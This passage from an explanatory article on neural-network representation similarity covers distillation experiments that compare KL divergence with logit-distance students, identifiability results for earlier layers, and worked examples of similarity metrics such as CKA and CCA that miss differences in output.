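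In a second experiment, small networks classified points on a plane by their angle from the centre. The researchers trained 20 networks, each from a different seed, at each of five widths from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those that were more than 90% accurate. Wider networks were more similar to one another in both their distributions, as measured by the new distance, and their representations. This suggests that the worst cases in the theorem become less likely as networks grow, though all these networks were tiny.

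The 2026 study tested whether the choice of distance matters when a student network learns from a teacher. Some students minimized KL divergence and others minimized the absolute or squared differences between logits. One dataset, SUB, contains images of birds in 33 classes, each labelled with an attribute such as the colour of the crest. The teacher had learned both classes and attributes, but the students learned only from its outputs for the classes. The researchers then trained linear probes to find the attribute from the context vector. Their averages over 25 students per method were:

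| SUB dataset | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

The KL student classified birds slightly better than its teacher but lost almost all the linearly readable information about attributes. Guessing would give 3%. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where KL students had a CCA of 0.52 and the others had about 0.77.

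On SUB, the students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimize it, so the two groups' outputs were not equally similar to the teacher's. The KL students may have failed partly because their training stopped at a higher KL divergence. A fairer test would compare students at the same KL divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work. They also warn that a teacher's logits for unlikely labels may be mostly noise, which a student trained on logit distance would learn to copy. This could be a serious problem for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, since nearly all of them are implausible at any given position.

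Language models often have similar activations, as the comparisons of Pythia with Mamba showed. The theorems imply that a small KL divergence alone can't explain this. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that early training may contribute, and cite evidence that similarity rises when models share data and tasks. A quantized copy's similarity to the original is easier to explain, because their parameters are nearly the same.

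### Earlier layers

Even when two models' outputs are identical, the linear theorem applies only to the last activation. Earlier layers can compute the same result in different ways. Suppose one network computes a² − b² by squaring both numbers and subtracting, and another computes (a + b)(a − b). For a = 3 and b = 2, the first network's intermediate values are 9 and 4, and the second's are 5 and 1. For a = −3 and b = 2, the first's are still 9 and 4, but the second's are −1 and −5. The two networks' outputs are always equal, but no map, even a nonlinear one, could recover the second's intermediate values from the first's.

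Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a guarantee for earlier layers under an extra condition. The later layers must not stretch or shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + L. If training fully determines a model's outputs, its intermediate activations will then match between training runs up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

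c √(2L + L²)

where c doesn't depend on the model. The square root is 0.46 if distances can change by 10%, and 1.73 if they can double. The multiplication in the second network breaks the condition, because it turns two numbers into one and so erases some differences completely. Nelson and colleagues note that the condition is hard to test on real networks, although several common training techniques push networks towards it.

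### From similar activations to similar outputs

Similar activations don't guarantee similar outputs either, because the outputs also depend on the token vectors. Suppose all the context vectors of the first model in the four-token example are turned 45 degrees anticlockwise, and all its token vectors 45 degrees clockwise. The context vector that pointed at "tea" now points at "coffee", and the other three also point at the wrong token, so top-token agreement with the original is 0%. But CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance all ignore rotation, so they rate each set of vectors as a perfect match for the original set. The 2026 study gives a similar example with five labels.

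To rule out such cases, Nielsen and colleagues define a dissimilarity that compares the context vectors using the map implied by the two models' token vectors, rather than the best-fitting map. It averages the error over every possible choice of a reference token and d other tokens. For models that meet a slightly stronger diversity condition, the dissimilarity is zero exactly when their distributions are identical. A large vocabulary has too many token combinations to check them all, so applying the measure to a language model would require sampling.

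Activations can also score as highly similar despite a difference that affects the output. Suppose two models' activations have the same first number but unrelated second numbers, and the first varies ten times as much as the second. Their CKA is 0.9999. If the token vectors respond only to the second number, the models' predictions are unrelated. Ognev and colleagues' autoencoders are a milder example from real language models. The activations they rebuilt captured most of the variance but still changed the predictions.
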